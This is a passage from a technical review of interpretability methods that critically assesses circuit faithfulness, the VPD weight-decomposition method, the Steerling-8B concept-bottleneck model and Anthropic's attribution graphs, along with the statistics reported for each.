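To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections shared by all five sets' circuits and added those found in only one set's circuit. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the set that the added connections came from (the source set) and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other sets was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on the source set. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three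 of the five sets' circuits recovered nearly all of the full circuits' performance.

To check that their test could detect a difference if one existed, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from a memorised table when given another. In six models, they first confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different parts. The circuits for the two rules then shared only 21 percent of their connections, and the parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

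They also repeated the main comparison on subject-verb agreement. The extra connections again helped almost as much on other bands, at 94 to 99 percent. But circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, so the size difference in the copying task may not generalize. These results only partly support the link that Kervadec and colleagues found between rare words and larger traces.

These results don't contradict those of Rai and colleagues, who changed the form or content of the prompts and found that performance often failed to carry over. But the results here weaken any argument that relies on overlap alone. For example, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates for subject-verb agreement whose circuits in GPT-2 Small had almost nothing in common. That alone can't establish that the model handles the two groups differently.

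### Whether a circuit is specific to its task

A circuit that matches the model on every prompt could still reveal little about the task if the model needs the same parts for every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested six tasks on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10 percent of parts with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of the prompts. They built one version from attention heads and whole MLPs, and another from single neurons.

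They measured consistency as the share of each prompt's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they switched off each task's circuit and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from switching off other tasks' circuits.

| Parts | Share of a prompt's circuit in the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost from switching off the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
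| Attention heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

When circuits are built from larger parts, such as MLPs, most prompts in a task share a circuit, but switching off another task's circuit does almost as much damage as switching off the task's own. In one model, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLPs. Neurons distinguish the tasks well, but hardly any neuron recurs across the prompts of one task, so a single list of neurons describes few individual predictions. Features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tested them.

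The scoring method affected which parts a circuit contained more than the task did. With the larger parts, circuits found by two methods on the same task shared 23 percent of their combined parts, while circuits found by one method on two different tasks shared 56 percent.

Faithfulness can also depend on what counts as part of the circuit. Many studies keep all outgoing connections from every part in the circuit, even those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the connections common to all five of their sets with and without the rejected ones. In the largest Pythia model, keeping the rejected connections raised accuracy by 85 percentage points, so nearly all of the apparent success came from connections outside the stated explanation.

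## Weight decomposition, where a token uses 205 parts on average

Most of the task circuits above use parts the network already has, such as attention heads. Weight decomposition first learns new parts from the network's weights, then selects from them separately at each token. Bushnaq and colleagues, led by a team at the interpretability company Goodfire, applied a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed the 28 million parameters outside the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back. On average, 205 of the resulting parts are active at each token.

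### Splitting up a weight matrix

A weight matrix turns one activation vector into another. VPD rewrites each matrix W as a sum:

**W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ**

Each term uvᵀ is a component, a rank-one matrix that detects one direction and writes another. Given an activation x, it computes v · x, which measures how far x points in the direction v, and outputs u multiplied by that number. If v is (1, 0), u is (0, 2) and x is (3, 5), then v · x is 3 and the output is (0, 6). The sum can have more components than the matrix has rows or columns, because a network may fit more operations into a layer than the layer has dimensions. Δ is the difference between the matrix and the sum of its components, and training keeps it small.

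VPD has two main predecessors. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, in which every component was as large as the whole network, so 1,000 components took up as much memory as 1,000 networks. The user also had to choose in advance how many components should be active on a typical input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* introduced the second, which used rank-one components and let the number of active components vary between inputs, but tested it only on toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) then extended that method to small transformers. VPD is the first of these methods to decompose a full language model.

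### Deciding which components a token needs

A component is causally important on a token if removing it, fully or partly, would change the model's output. Checking every combination of components is impossible, so VPD trains a second network, the causal importance function, to estimate a value g for each component at each token. A g of 0 means we should be able to remove the component without changing the output, and a g of 1 means the component has to be kept.

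This second network's published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as in the model it helps to explain. It also takes the whole text as input, including later tokens. VPD lists the components that a token uses, but the rule for when each one becomes important is inside this second network, which is itself unexplained, so the researchers have to infer the rule from examples.

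A minimality loss keeps the list short. It sums gᵖ over all the components, then averages that sum over the tokens in a batch. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. A component with a g of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the sum at p = 2, but about 0.16 at p = 0.4. The larger penalty pushes small values towards exactly 0.

A further penalty discourages components that do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen components that did one job when v · x was positive and another when it was negative. The penalty is larger for one component that is important on many tokens than for two components that divide those tokens between them. For example, one component with a g of 1 on 1,000 tokens in a batch adds 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,970, to the penalty. Two components with a g of 1 on 500 tokens each add a total of about 8,970.

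### Random and adversarial ablation

Training also has to check that the supposedly unimportant components really are removable. VPD multiplies each component by a number m:

**m = g + (1 − g) × r**

Here r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, m is always 1 and the component stays fully on. If g is 0.6, m ranges from 0.6 to 1, and if g is 0, m ranges from 0 to 1. The output should stay the same for every choice of r.

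VPD's immediate predecessor picked r at random, which rarely finds the most damaging combinations. With thousands of components, a random ablation almost never removes all those that push the output one way while keeping all those that push it the other way. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained only with random ablations still had settings of r that made the output worse than random guessing. VPD therefore adds an adversary, an optimiser that repeatedly adjusts r to maximise the KL divergence from the original output. VPD trains the components and the importance function to keep this divergence small under both random and adversarial ablations.

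### An average without a spread

The decomposition began with 38,912 components. After training, 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The average token used 205 of these live components, or 2.1 percent, with about 45 in the first layer, 19 in the second, 50 in the third and 92 in the fourth.

By Markov's inequality, this mean alone allows up to one token position in ten to use 2,050 components or more. About 2 percent could use every live component. Real positions may be far from these limits, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't publish a percentile, standard deviation or maximum across positions. The minimality loss is an average over tokens, so it doesn't show the spread either. Ignoring the values between 0 and 1, 100 tokens with 205 components each give the same loss as 99 with 155 and one with 5,155.

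Components differ greatly in how often they matter. One that helps attention look at recent tokens is important on 99.8 percent of tokens, while others matter mostly on the first few tokens of a text. The count of 9,972 "live" components could leave out parts that only rare inputs need. A component that is fully important on one token in two million is excluded because its average importance falls below the threshold.

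Each component consists of two vectors with between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers in total, so the 205 components that a token uses on average contain at least 300,000 numbers. To understand these components, readers depend on short labels written by another language model.

### From a token to a prediction

An average of 205 components are active at each token position, but a prediction also depends on the components active at earlier positions. In a text of 100 tokens, the last prediction could draw on about 20,500 active components, counting a component once for each position where it is active. To explain a single word, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore prune the list further, to the components that matter for that word.

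The main example is "The princess lost her crown," in which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after the first three words. At an average of 205 per token, those three tokens would have about 615 active components. Two searches pruned this list. The first only required "her" to have a high probability with the other components off, and the second also required the result to hold under random and adversarial ablations.

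| Search | Components kept | "her" with the others off | "her" under random ablation | "her" under adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others off | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial ablation | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six components carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The six also produce "her" after "The lady lost". But they leave out whatever suppresses competing predictions, so an adversary that turns some of the removed components back on can almost eliminate the prediction of "her". A third search, which used only random ablations, kept 14 components that were just as fragile.

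A second example supports the adversarial test. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing a group of attention components at "v" from the intact model lowered this to 0.015. Removing the same group from the explanation lowered the probability to 0.021 under adversarial ablation, but left it at about 1.000 when the other components were simply switched off. Only the adversarial test showed that the group mattered, as it did in the intact model.

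Neither explanation of "her" is faithful enough to count toward coverage. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With the other components off, the 6-part explanation gives it 0.895 and the 150-part one gives it 1.000. The total variation distances are at least 0.31 and 0.41, far above a limit of 0.10. The searches rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a version that would match the full output but didn't use it here.

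The team's four adversarially pruned explanations have between 150 and 162 components. This narrow range is weak evidence about how explanation size varies, because the researchers picked the prompts and set the strength of the size penalty separately for each prompt.

### What the active components recover

Language models are usually scored by their loss on new text, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The original model's loss is 2.71. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the components with an importance above zero at each token, the loss rose to 2.94. The typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean of q) fell from about 6.7 percent to 5.3 percent.

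"Explaining Every Prediction" also reports this result as pretraining compute recovered. The original model had a loss of 2.94 when it was 11.8 percent of the way through training, so the active components predict text about as well as that early version did. The measure makes small increases in loss look large, because models improve slowly late in training. With every component fully on and only Δ missing, the loss rises by 0.01 to 2.72, but the compute recovered falls to 82.4 percent. With random ablations, the compute recovered is 26.9 percent.

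For comparison, the GPT-4 dictionary described earlier recovered about 10 percent while replacing activations at a single layer, whereas VPD replaces all 24 matrices it decomposes. But GPT-4 is a much larger model, and Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

Loss compares the components' predictions with the text, not with the original model's predictions, and it is also an average. We don't have the distribution of sizes or errors, so we can't calculate VPD's coverage for any size budget or error limit.

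### A lookup table with perfect explanations

A decomposition judged only on whether its explanations are small and accurate can score well while explaining nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with a lookup table that has one component for each text in the training set. Each component makes the network give exactly the right output on its text, and has an importance of 1 on that text and 0 on all others. One leftover component, always unimportant, makes the components sum to the original weights.

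Every explanation now has a size of 1 and an error of 0, so coverage on the training set is 100 percent for any size budget and error limit. But someone could build these components from the model's outputs without looking at how the model works, and the components would be useless on new text.

The simplest case is a model that multiplies its input by a single weight of 3. A lookup table for two inputs could have a component of 3 for the first input, another of 3 for the second, and a leftover of −3. On the first input, keeping only the first component gives the right answer, and so does keeping all three, since 3 + 3 − 3 = 3. Only the combinations in between show that the components are just a lookup table. Keeping the first two gives a weight of 6, and keeping the first and the leftover gives 0.

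This is why VPD requires the output to stay the same under every combination of ablations. In the correct decomposition, the weight of 3 is a single component that is important on both inputs, and there are no other components that could change the output.

The same requirement allows explanations to be combined. If one set of components robustly explains the model's output on one text, and a second set does the same for another text, a network containing both sets should give the right output on both texts. Researchers could then build up from single predictions to a whole behaviour, such as closing brackets, and eventually to the entire model. With the lookup table, however, combining the explanations of the two inputs gives the weight of 6, which is wrong for both.

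Some evidence suggests that VPD avoids memorising. With anywhere from half to four times the usual number of components available, it used between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary, and many of the new features were narrower versions of old ones.

VPD's components were also less sensitive to how they were tested. Transcoders were trained to replace all four MLPs, with each receiving the original model's activations. When tested the same way, the best of these raised the loss by only 0.18. When each transcoder instead received activations containing errors from earlier ones, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised the loss by about 0.3 to 0.4 in both tests.

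But robustness doesn't mean there is one correct list of parts. When the team repeated the decomposition from different random starts, the closest matches between components had an average similarity of only 0.28, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.01 for untrained components. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many different decompositions may be equally faithful. If so, two different explanations of the same prediction could both be right.

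### How much robustness to demand

VPD is less robust when the adversary optimises for longer. On a batch of 128 texts with 512 tokens each, the average KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. The last two figures are well above 10.8, the highest divergence possible if the network gave every token equal probability. The stronger adversaries therefore made the network confidently wrong by changing only components that were supposed to be at least partly removable.

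Bushnaq and colleagues reply that an unrestricted adversary can exploit the noise from unused parts even in a good decomposition. Suppose 1,000 unused parts each add or subtract 0.01 at random. Most of the noise cancels, leaving a total of about 0.3. An adversary that removes the half that subtract leaves a total of about 5. To withstand this, we would have to count all the noisy parts as important, which would turn a short, useful explanation into a very long one.

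To limit the problem, the evaluation forces the adversary to use the same r for each component throughout the batch. Noise that raises the output on one token may lower it on the next, so a shared setting can't exploit much of it. Noise is therefore a poor explanation for the divergence of 40.2, which the adversary reached with one setting for more than 65,000 token positions. The decomposition probably has systematic faults as well. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is less robust than they would like and suspect much greater robustness is possible.

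"Explaining Every Prediction" proposes a practical standard that requires robustness only to ablations people are likely to perform, on the inputs they care about. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove a particular group of components. That group is unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text, and if it did, the damage might be limited to that text.

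This works well for editing, where someone chooses the ablation and can test the result. The team tried one edit, changing a single component so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. With 947 training examples, an ordinary fine-tuning method had fewer side effects than the edit. With only 10, it had fewer on nearby text but more on text in general. The researchers chose a task that involved few components, so a typical edit might do worse.

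The practical standard accepts failures on a few inputs if the model behaves as expected on the vast majority. This makes it less convincing for a claim to explain every prediction, which has to include those few inputs. A long list of components may be the correct explanation if noise from supposedly unused parts affects the output.

It is also unclear whether training for robustness helps in larger models. In a post about VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues called weight decomposition more or less ready for the models people care about. A few months later, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai tried VPD on one matrix from each of three larger models (*Weights Read and Write Features*, 2026). They gave a language model four texts on which a component was active and one text from another component, and asked it to find the odd one out. For Gemma 2 2B, the language model found it 20 percent of the time with VPD's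 components, no better than chance, and 62 percent of the time with components from their own method.

Cao and colleagues' method links each component to a feature in the model's activations and trains the components to reproduce the matrix's own output rather than the model's. They left out VPD's ablation losses because these had mixed or negative effects in their tests. This made the components more coherent but not necessarily more robust, and a method can memorise more easily without ablation. The comparison may also be unfair to VPD, which needs careful tuning for each new model.

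### The worst ablation and the worst input

VPD's adversary searches for the worst ablation, while the test of task circuits by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the worst inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* defines each kind of robustness separately. Its guarantee over a whole region of inputs, mentioned earlier, keeps the removed parts at fixed values. A circuit is instead patching-robust if it stays within a set error on a fixed list of inputs, whatever values the removed parts take from inputs in the region. The paper's method can certify both kinds at once for small image classifiers.

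A search for the worst shared ablation can miss the worst input. The table gives made-up error values for four inputs under three ablation patterns.

| Input | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| K | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| L | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| M | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.90 | |

An adversary that must use one pattern for every input picks pattern 3, which has the highest average error, so the published score is 0.90. Input M has the highest average error across patterns and by far the largest single error, but under pattern 3 it has the smallest error of the four inputs. VPD's figures of 0.83 to 40.2 are also averages over inputs under the worst ablation the adversary could find.

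Running a separate adversary on each input would find M, but the adversary could also exploit the noise on that input. When pruning for one prompt, Bushnaq and colleagues can't share the ablation across texts, so they let the adversary control only the components that the causal importance function marked as important somewhere in the prompt, and they ablate the rest randomly. If the function fails to mark an important component on an unusual input, the adversary cannot expose the mistake.

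## Steerling-8B, a model said to explain every token

Weight decomposition looks for parts in a finished model, whereas the company Guide Labs trains language models with named parts built in. In February 2026, it announced a model with 8 billion parameters that, according to *Steerling-8B* (2026), "can explain every token it produces". The three kinds of explanation are the parts of the prompt that influenced the output, the concepts the model used, and related passages from its training data.

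### A layer of named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer whose units stand for ideas that people can name. In the original version, a classifier estimates which concepts are present in its input, such as stripes or hooves in a photograph, and predicts the label from those estimates alone. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to Steerling-8B.

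To build a list of concepts, they had a language model tag 44 million short passages, grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, and merged the groups into about 33,700 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". They then trained a smaller model to label all 11 billion passages in the training data.

Steerling's transformer has 32 layers and produces a final vector, h, of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would send h straight to its output layer. In Steerling, one small network first estimates a strength between 0 and 1 for each supervised concept, meaning those on the list. Another does the same for about 101,000 "discovered" concepts, which have no labels during training. Each concept has its own direction, and the model splits h into three parts:

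**h = k + u + r**

Here k is the sum of the supervised concepts' directions, each multiplied by its strength, and u is the same sum for the discovered concepts. The residual r is what remains. Training encourages the discovered concepts to represent what the supervised ones miss, and randomly drops the residual so that the model relies on it less.

The output layer gives every possible next token a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. The score therefore splits in the same way as the vector does. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, give the contribution of one concept to one token's score:

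**contribution = strength × (concept's direction · token's output weights)**

The table shows an invented split for the token after "The capital of France is". "Match" is the product in brackets.

| Part | Strength | Match with "Paris" | Adds to "Paris" | Match with "London" | Adds to "London" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "European capitals" (supervised) | 0.8 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| "French culture" (supervised) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
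| A discovered concept | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| Residual | | | 0.6 | | −0.6 |
| Score | | | 8.0 | | 7.0 |

The contributions add up exactly to each score. But probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the largest contribution, from "European capitals", does not favour Paris over London. If these were the only two tokens, Paris would have a probability of 73 percent. The residual is smaller but matters more to this prediction. Without it, the scores would be 7.4 and 7.6, and the probability of Paris would fall to 45 percent.

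### What an exact split guarantees

The split is exact for every token because r is defined as the remainder. It would also be exact with random directions, or in any other transformer whose final vector was split this way. If Steerling's concept networks gave every concept a strength of zero, r would equal h and the output would not change.

Steerling therefore explains every token in the weakest sense, that the method always returns something. Its explanations are always faithful only if the residual counts as part of them, and the residual has no name or description.

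The design that Ismail and colleagues described in December 2025 had no such residual. It passed only k + u to the output layer, so every prediction had to go through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in models with about 1.5 billion parameters. They used HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, on which guessing would score 25 percent. Accuracy levelled off at about 31 percent without the residual, compared with 36 percent with it. They kept the residual to avoid this loss of capability.

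From the second stage of training onward, the model uses at most 32 supervised and 128 discovered concepts for each token. If explaining a token takes more than 160 concepts, the residual grows rather than the list, as in a sparse autoencoder that allows a fixed number of features per token.

These 160 concepts explain only the last step, from the final vector to the scores. They don't show how the attention heads and MLPs in 32 layers compute the concepts' strengths, so 160 isn't comparable to the 205 components per token in weight decomposition, which are spread through the whole network. Madsen and colleagues state that their guarantee applies to particular questions about an output, not to every neuron or attention head. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the same work, calls Steerling "not a fully transparent model".

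Madsen and colleagues also report each concept's contribution to a whole passage, which they calculate by adding up its contributions to the passage's tokens. A concept that adds 3 to one token's score and subtracts 3 from another's would then appear to have contributed nothing.

### Prompt tokens and training passages

The other two kinds of explanation are less exact. To measure a prompt token's influence, Madsen and colleagues start with a blank in its place, move in small steps from the blank's vector to the token's, and add up the estimated changes in the output score. Steerling is a diffusion model trained to fill in blanked-out tokens, so its training already uses blanks to represent missing information. An ordinary language model has no equivalent. But the intermediate vectors are mixtures of a blank and a token, which Steerling never sees in training.

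To link output to training data, the system compares a passage of output with the 11 billion stored passages and returns the most similar ones, even when the closest match is poor. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs said that it traced outputs to the training documents that "shaped" them. But the results displayed for a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational include a fragment from a post called "Changing culture through language". In the later paper, Madsen and colleagues claim only similarity and state that the method doesn't measure whether a passage influenced the output.

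### What the 84 percent measures

When it released the model, Guide Labs reported that over 84 percent of "token-level contribution" on held-out text came from the concepts. Madsen and colleagues define the measure as follows, where K, U and R are the amounts that the supervised concepts, the discovered concepts and the residual add to a token's score:

**concept contribution = (|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |R|)**

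The reported averages are 85.1 percent after the main training run, 87.6 percent after the second stage, and 89.3 percent after training to follow instructions.

In the Paris example, the concept contribution is 7.4 / 8.0, or 92.5 percent, even though the residual decides which token scores highest. The concept contribution can also be high when the concepts nearly cancel out. If K is 10, U is −9 and R is 1, it is 95 percent, but the score is 2 and half of that comes from the residual.

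Many tokens could still be poorly explained despite the good average. If the residual's average share is 16 percent, then by Markov's inequality it could make up half or more of the total for as many as 32 percent of tokens. With the later figure of 89.3 percent, the limit is still about 21 percent of tokens. The true numbers may be much lower, but finding out would require the distribution of the residual's share across tokens.

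Combining K and U also hides how much of a score comes from concepts that had names before training. The discovered concepts appear to matter a good deal. To save memory, Madsen and colleagues build the directions for all 101,000 discovered concepts from the same 256 directions. When they tried this on a smaller model, the concept contribution fell from about 90 to 80 percent, even though they left the supervised concepts' directions uncompressed.

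### Removing the residual

Since the exact split would hold for any set of directions, a better test is to remove the residual and check whether the model still works. Guide Labs did this and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the concepts carry most of the information needed for those tasks. It doesn't contradict the HellaSwag result, because the smaller model in that experiment was trained entirely without a residual, while Steerling was trained with one and learned to work when it was dropped out.

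Benchmark scores provide little information about rare tokens, though. If removing the residual ruined one answer in 1,000, accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. Many benchmarks also check only which answer the model ranks highest, so its probabilities could change considerably without affecting the score. Measuring coverage would require comparing the full output on each token with and without the residual.

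Steering experiments, which strengthen a concept to change the model's output, give some evidence about less common concepts. After the main training run, Madsen and colleagues added the directions of 72 randomly chosen concepts to the model's internal activations. A language model then rated how strongly each concept appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. The average rating was 1.07 with steering, 0.03 without it, and 0.91 when the researchers instead described the concept in the prompt. But the method often failed on less frequent concepts, and roughly a third never became active however strong the steering was.

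The researchers blamed this on the model never having encountered such changes in training, so they included some in the second stage. The average rating rose to 1.25, a clear improvement. Because this is again an average, the increase could have come mainly from concepts that already responded.

### Whether the names fit

For an explanation to be understandable, a concept's name must match what the concept does in the model. Madsen and colleagues tested the names of 100 concepts on the supervised list by showing volunteers the words that were unusually common in passages labelled with each concept. In 55 percent of responses, volunteers judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17 percent they found them incoherent or noisy.

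In a second round, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Names from the list averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other volunteers averaged 3.50. Names of similar but incorrect concepts scored 2.72 or lower. The list's names describe the labelled text well, at least for this sample. But the study doesn't test whether they describe what the concepts do inside Steerling, because the volunteers never saw that.

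Madsen and colleagues used a separate measure to evaluate the model itself. For a sample of concepts, they found the tokens whose scores each concept raises most, and asked a language model to rate how well those tokens fitted the concept's name. The average rating after the second stage was 3.77 out of 5. On that scale, 3 means that some tokens are relevant but many are off topic, and 4 means that most are relevant.

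This measures what a concept does when it is active, but not whether it is active at the right time. Guide Labs reported that Steerling detects supervised concepts with a score of 96.2 percent, where 50 percent is chance. The score is the probability that the model ranks a passage that contains a concept above one that doesn't. The labels for such tests come from the automatic labeller, which is imperfect. A language model rated how relevant the labeller's labels were to new passages, and they averaged 2.94 out of 5.

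The labels also apply to whole passages, so training doesn't specify which token a concept belongs to. If s₁, s₂ and so on are a concept's strengths at different tokens, training uses this estimate of whether the passage contains the concept:

**1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)…**

A strength of 0.1 at each of 30 tokens gives 96 percent. The model can therefore match the label by activating a concept weakly everywhere instead of strongly at the relevant word. A concept can appear in a token's explanation because it fits the passage, even if it has little to do with that token.

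Discovered concepts are named after training, based on the tokens they promote most. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken text encoding. On a coherence measure calculated from the model, most discovered concepts scored around 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for supervised ones. A language model rated the two groups as about equally clear, but it judged the names against the same tokens they were based on.

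### Building explanations in or finding them later

Adebayo (2024) argues in *Interpretable Intelligence* that reverse engineering has produced plausible explanations but not systems that people can reliably understand and steer. Adebayo is the chief executive of Guide Labs and co-wrote the paper on Steerling.

That paper gives more specific reasons. A classifier trained on a model's activations may detect information that the model never uses. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts find different features. Madsen and colleagues argue that these methods look for a structure that ordinary training does not encourage. If researchers choose the concepts first, explanations of separately trained models' outputs will at least use the same terms.

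The concept module seems to add only modest overhead. It accounts for about 4 percent of Steerling's parameters, and in paired training runs with and without one, Madsen and colleagues found that the penalty for including it did not grow with scale. But the argument about shared terms applies only to the supervised concepts, because two models need not discover the same additional ones.

In a forum post also called *Steerling-8B*, a sceptical reader argued that training concepts to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if those concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The test without the residual is evidence that Steerling-8B's concepts do have an effect, since the model could hardly have kept its benchmark scores otherwise. The exact split doesn't address the concern, because it would hold even if the concepts were irrelevant.

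A concept can have a real effect but a misleading name. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, known as concept leakage, and give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Suppose the concept's strength is 0.7 in passages about men's sport and 0.9 in passages about women's. The split would correctly show how much the concept added to each score, but a reader who saw only the name "sports" would miss the information about gender.

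To limit leakage, the researchers replaced the model's own estimates with the correct labels during the main training run, every time at first and half the time later on. In a smaller model, phasing out this replacement lowered the average rating for how well tokens fitted concept names from about 3.7 to 2.6. They still phased it out in Steerling's second stage, because no labels are available when people use the model. The rating held up, but it depends only on the concepts' directions, so it wouldn't detect information hidden in their strengths.

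In *Alignment Without Retraining*, Guide Labs reports that controlling the concepts also made the model safer, reducing the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful response from 80 to 29 percent. The company combined two methods. The first suppressed the concepts behind a harmful response, which relies on identifying the right ones. The second copied the whole pattern of concept strengths from the reply "I cannot help with that", which would work even if every concept had the wrong name.

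## How many predictions people have managed to understand

A small, faithful explanation can still teach its reader nothing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, arrived at particular words. By their own estimate, they felt they had gained "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

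### How to build an attribution graph

Each of the team's explanations is an attribution graph for one output token on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts by training a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLPs. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model". The one for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

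A replacement model often disagrees with the original. Researchers tested this on a smaller, 18-layer model, using a random sample of predictions that the model got right with less than 80 percent confidence. The largest replacement picked the same token as the original half the time. This is close to a coverage figure, but it reflects only the top token, and the sample leaves out the easiest predictions and the model's mistakes.

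To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes to make up the difference between the replacement's activations and the original's. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones. The replacement's output then matches the original's exactly, but the error nodes, like Steerling's residual, explain nothing.

With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

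**contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t**

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2. These contributions are the edges of the graph. The nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the most likely outputs.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune those with little influence on the output. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, which can still mean hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues score the result for completeness, which is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features still in the graph. Here are four versions of the graph for a prompt about an acronym:

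| Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Someone could draw 27 nodes by hand, but by this measure the drawing would leave out 42 percent of what matters.

Finally, the researchers label each feature by reading texts that activate it, and group features with similar roles into "supernodes". They tried to automate the grouping, but no method handled every case. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique that would reduce this work.

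### From Dallas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might work out the state first and then the capital.

The prompt has about ten tokens, so at the average rate about 2,350 features would be active. The team's simplified diagram reduces them to a few groups. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both promote "say Austin". The full graph also has direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

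Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it give answers that weren't capitals. The researchers then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, found using a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Someone who can predict the effect of such a swap has learned something about the model that they couldn't learn by counting the nodes in the graph.

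### What kind of number a quarter is

Lindsey and colleagues present the one-quarter figure as an informal impression that is hard to quantify. They don't say how many prompts they tried or what counted as "satisfying", so another team couldn't repeat the count. If they understood 5 prompts out of 20, the true rate for prompts of that kind could plausibly be from 9 to 49 percent. With 50 out of 200, the range would be 19 to 32 percent.

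The choice of prompts adds more uncertainty than the sample size. The researchers picked the prompts themselves, and it isn't obvious which way this biases the estimate. Ordinary text contains many easy predictions, such as the end of a stock phrase, and these might be simpler to explain than a two-step puzzle. But the team had not applied the method to prompts longer than about 100 tokens, and in a conversation of 2,000 tokens, only the first 5 percent of predictions have so little text before them.

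Lindsey and colleagues say that even these successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A researcher can be satisfied with a graph whose error is far above the limit that coverage requires.

A researcher can also be satisfied with an explanation they have misread. When studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check a feature's label against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found that they had mislabelled several features. For example, they had mistaken a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for a feature for any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be worse for subjects like refusals, where there is no complete list of cases to check.

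Reading one graph can take a researcher more than an hour. At an hour per token, a 300-token reply would take one person more than seven working weeks.

### Where the graphs fail

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists six situations in which the method gives little insight:

| Situation | Why the graph doesn't help |
|---|---|
| The reasoning spans several sentences | A graph explains one token, and it may be unclear which one matters |
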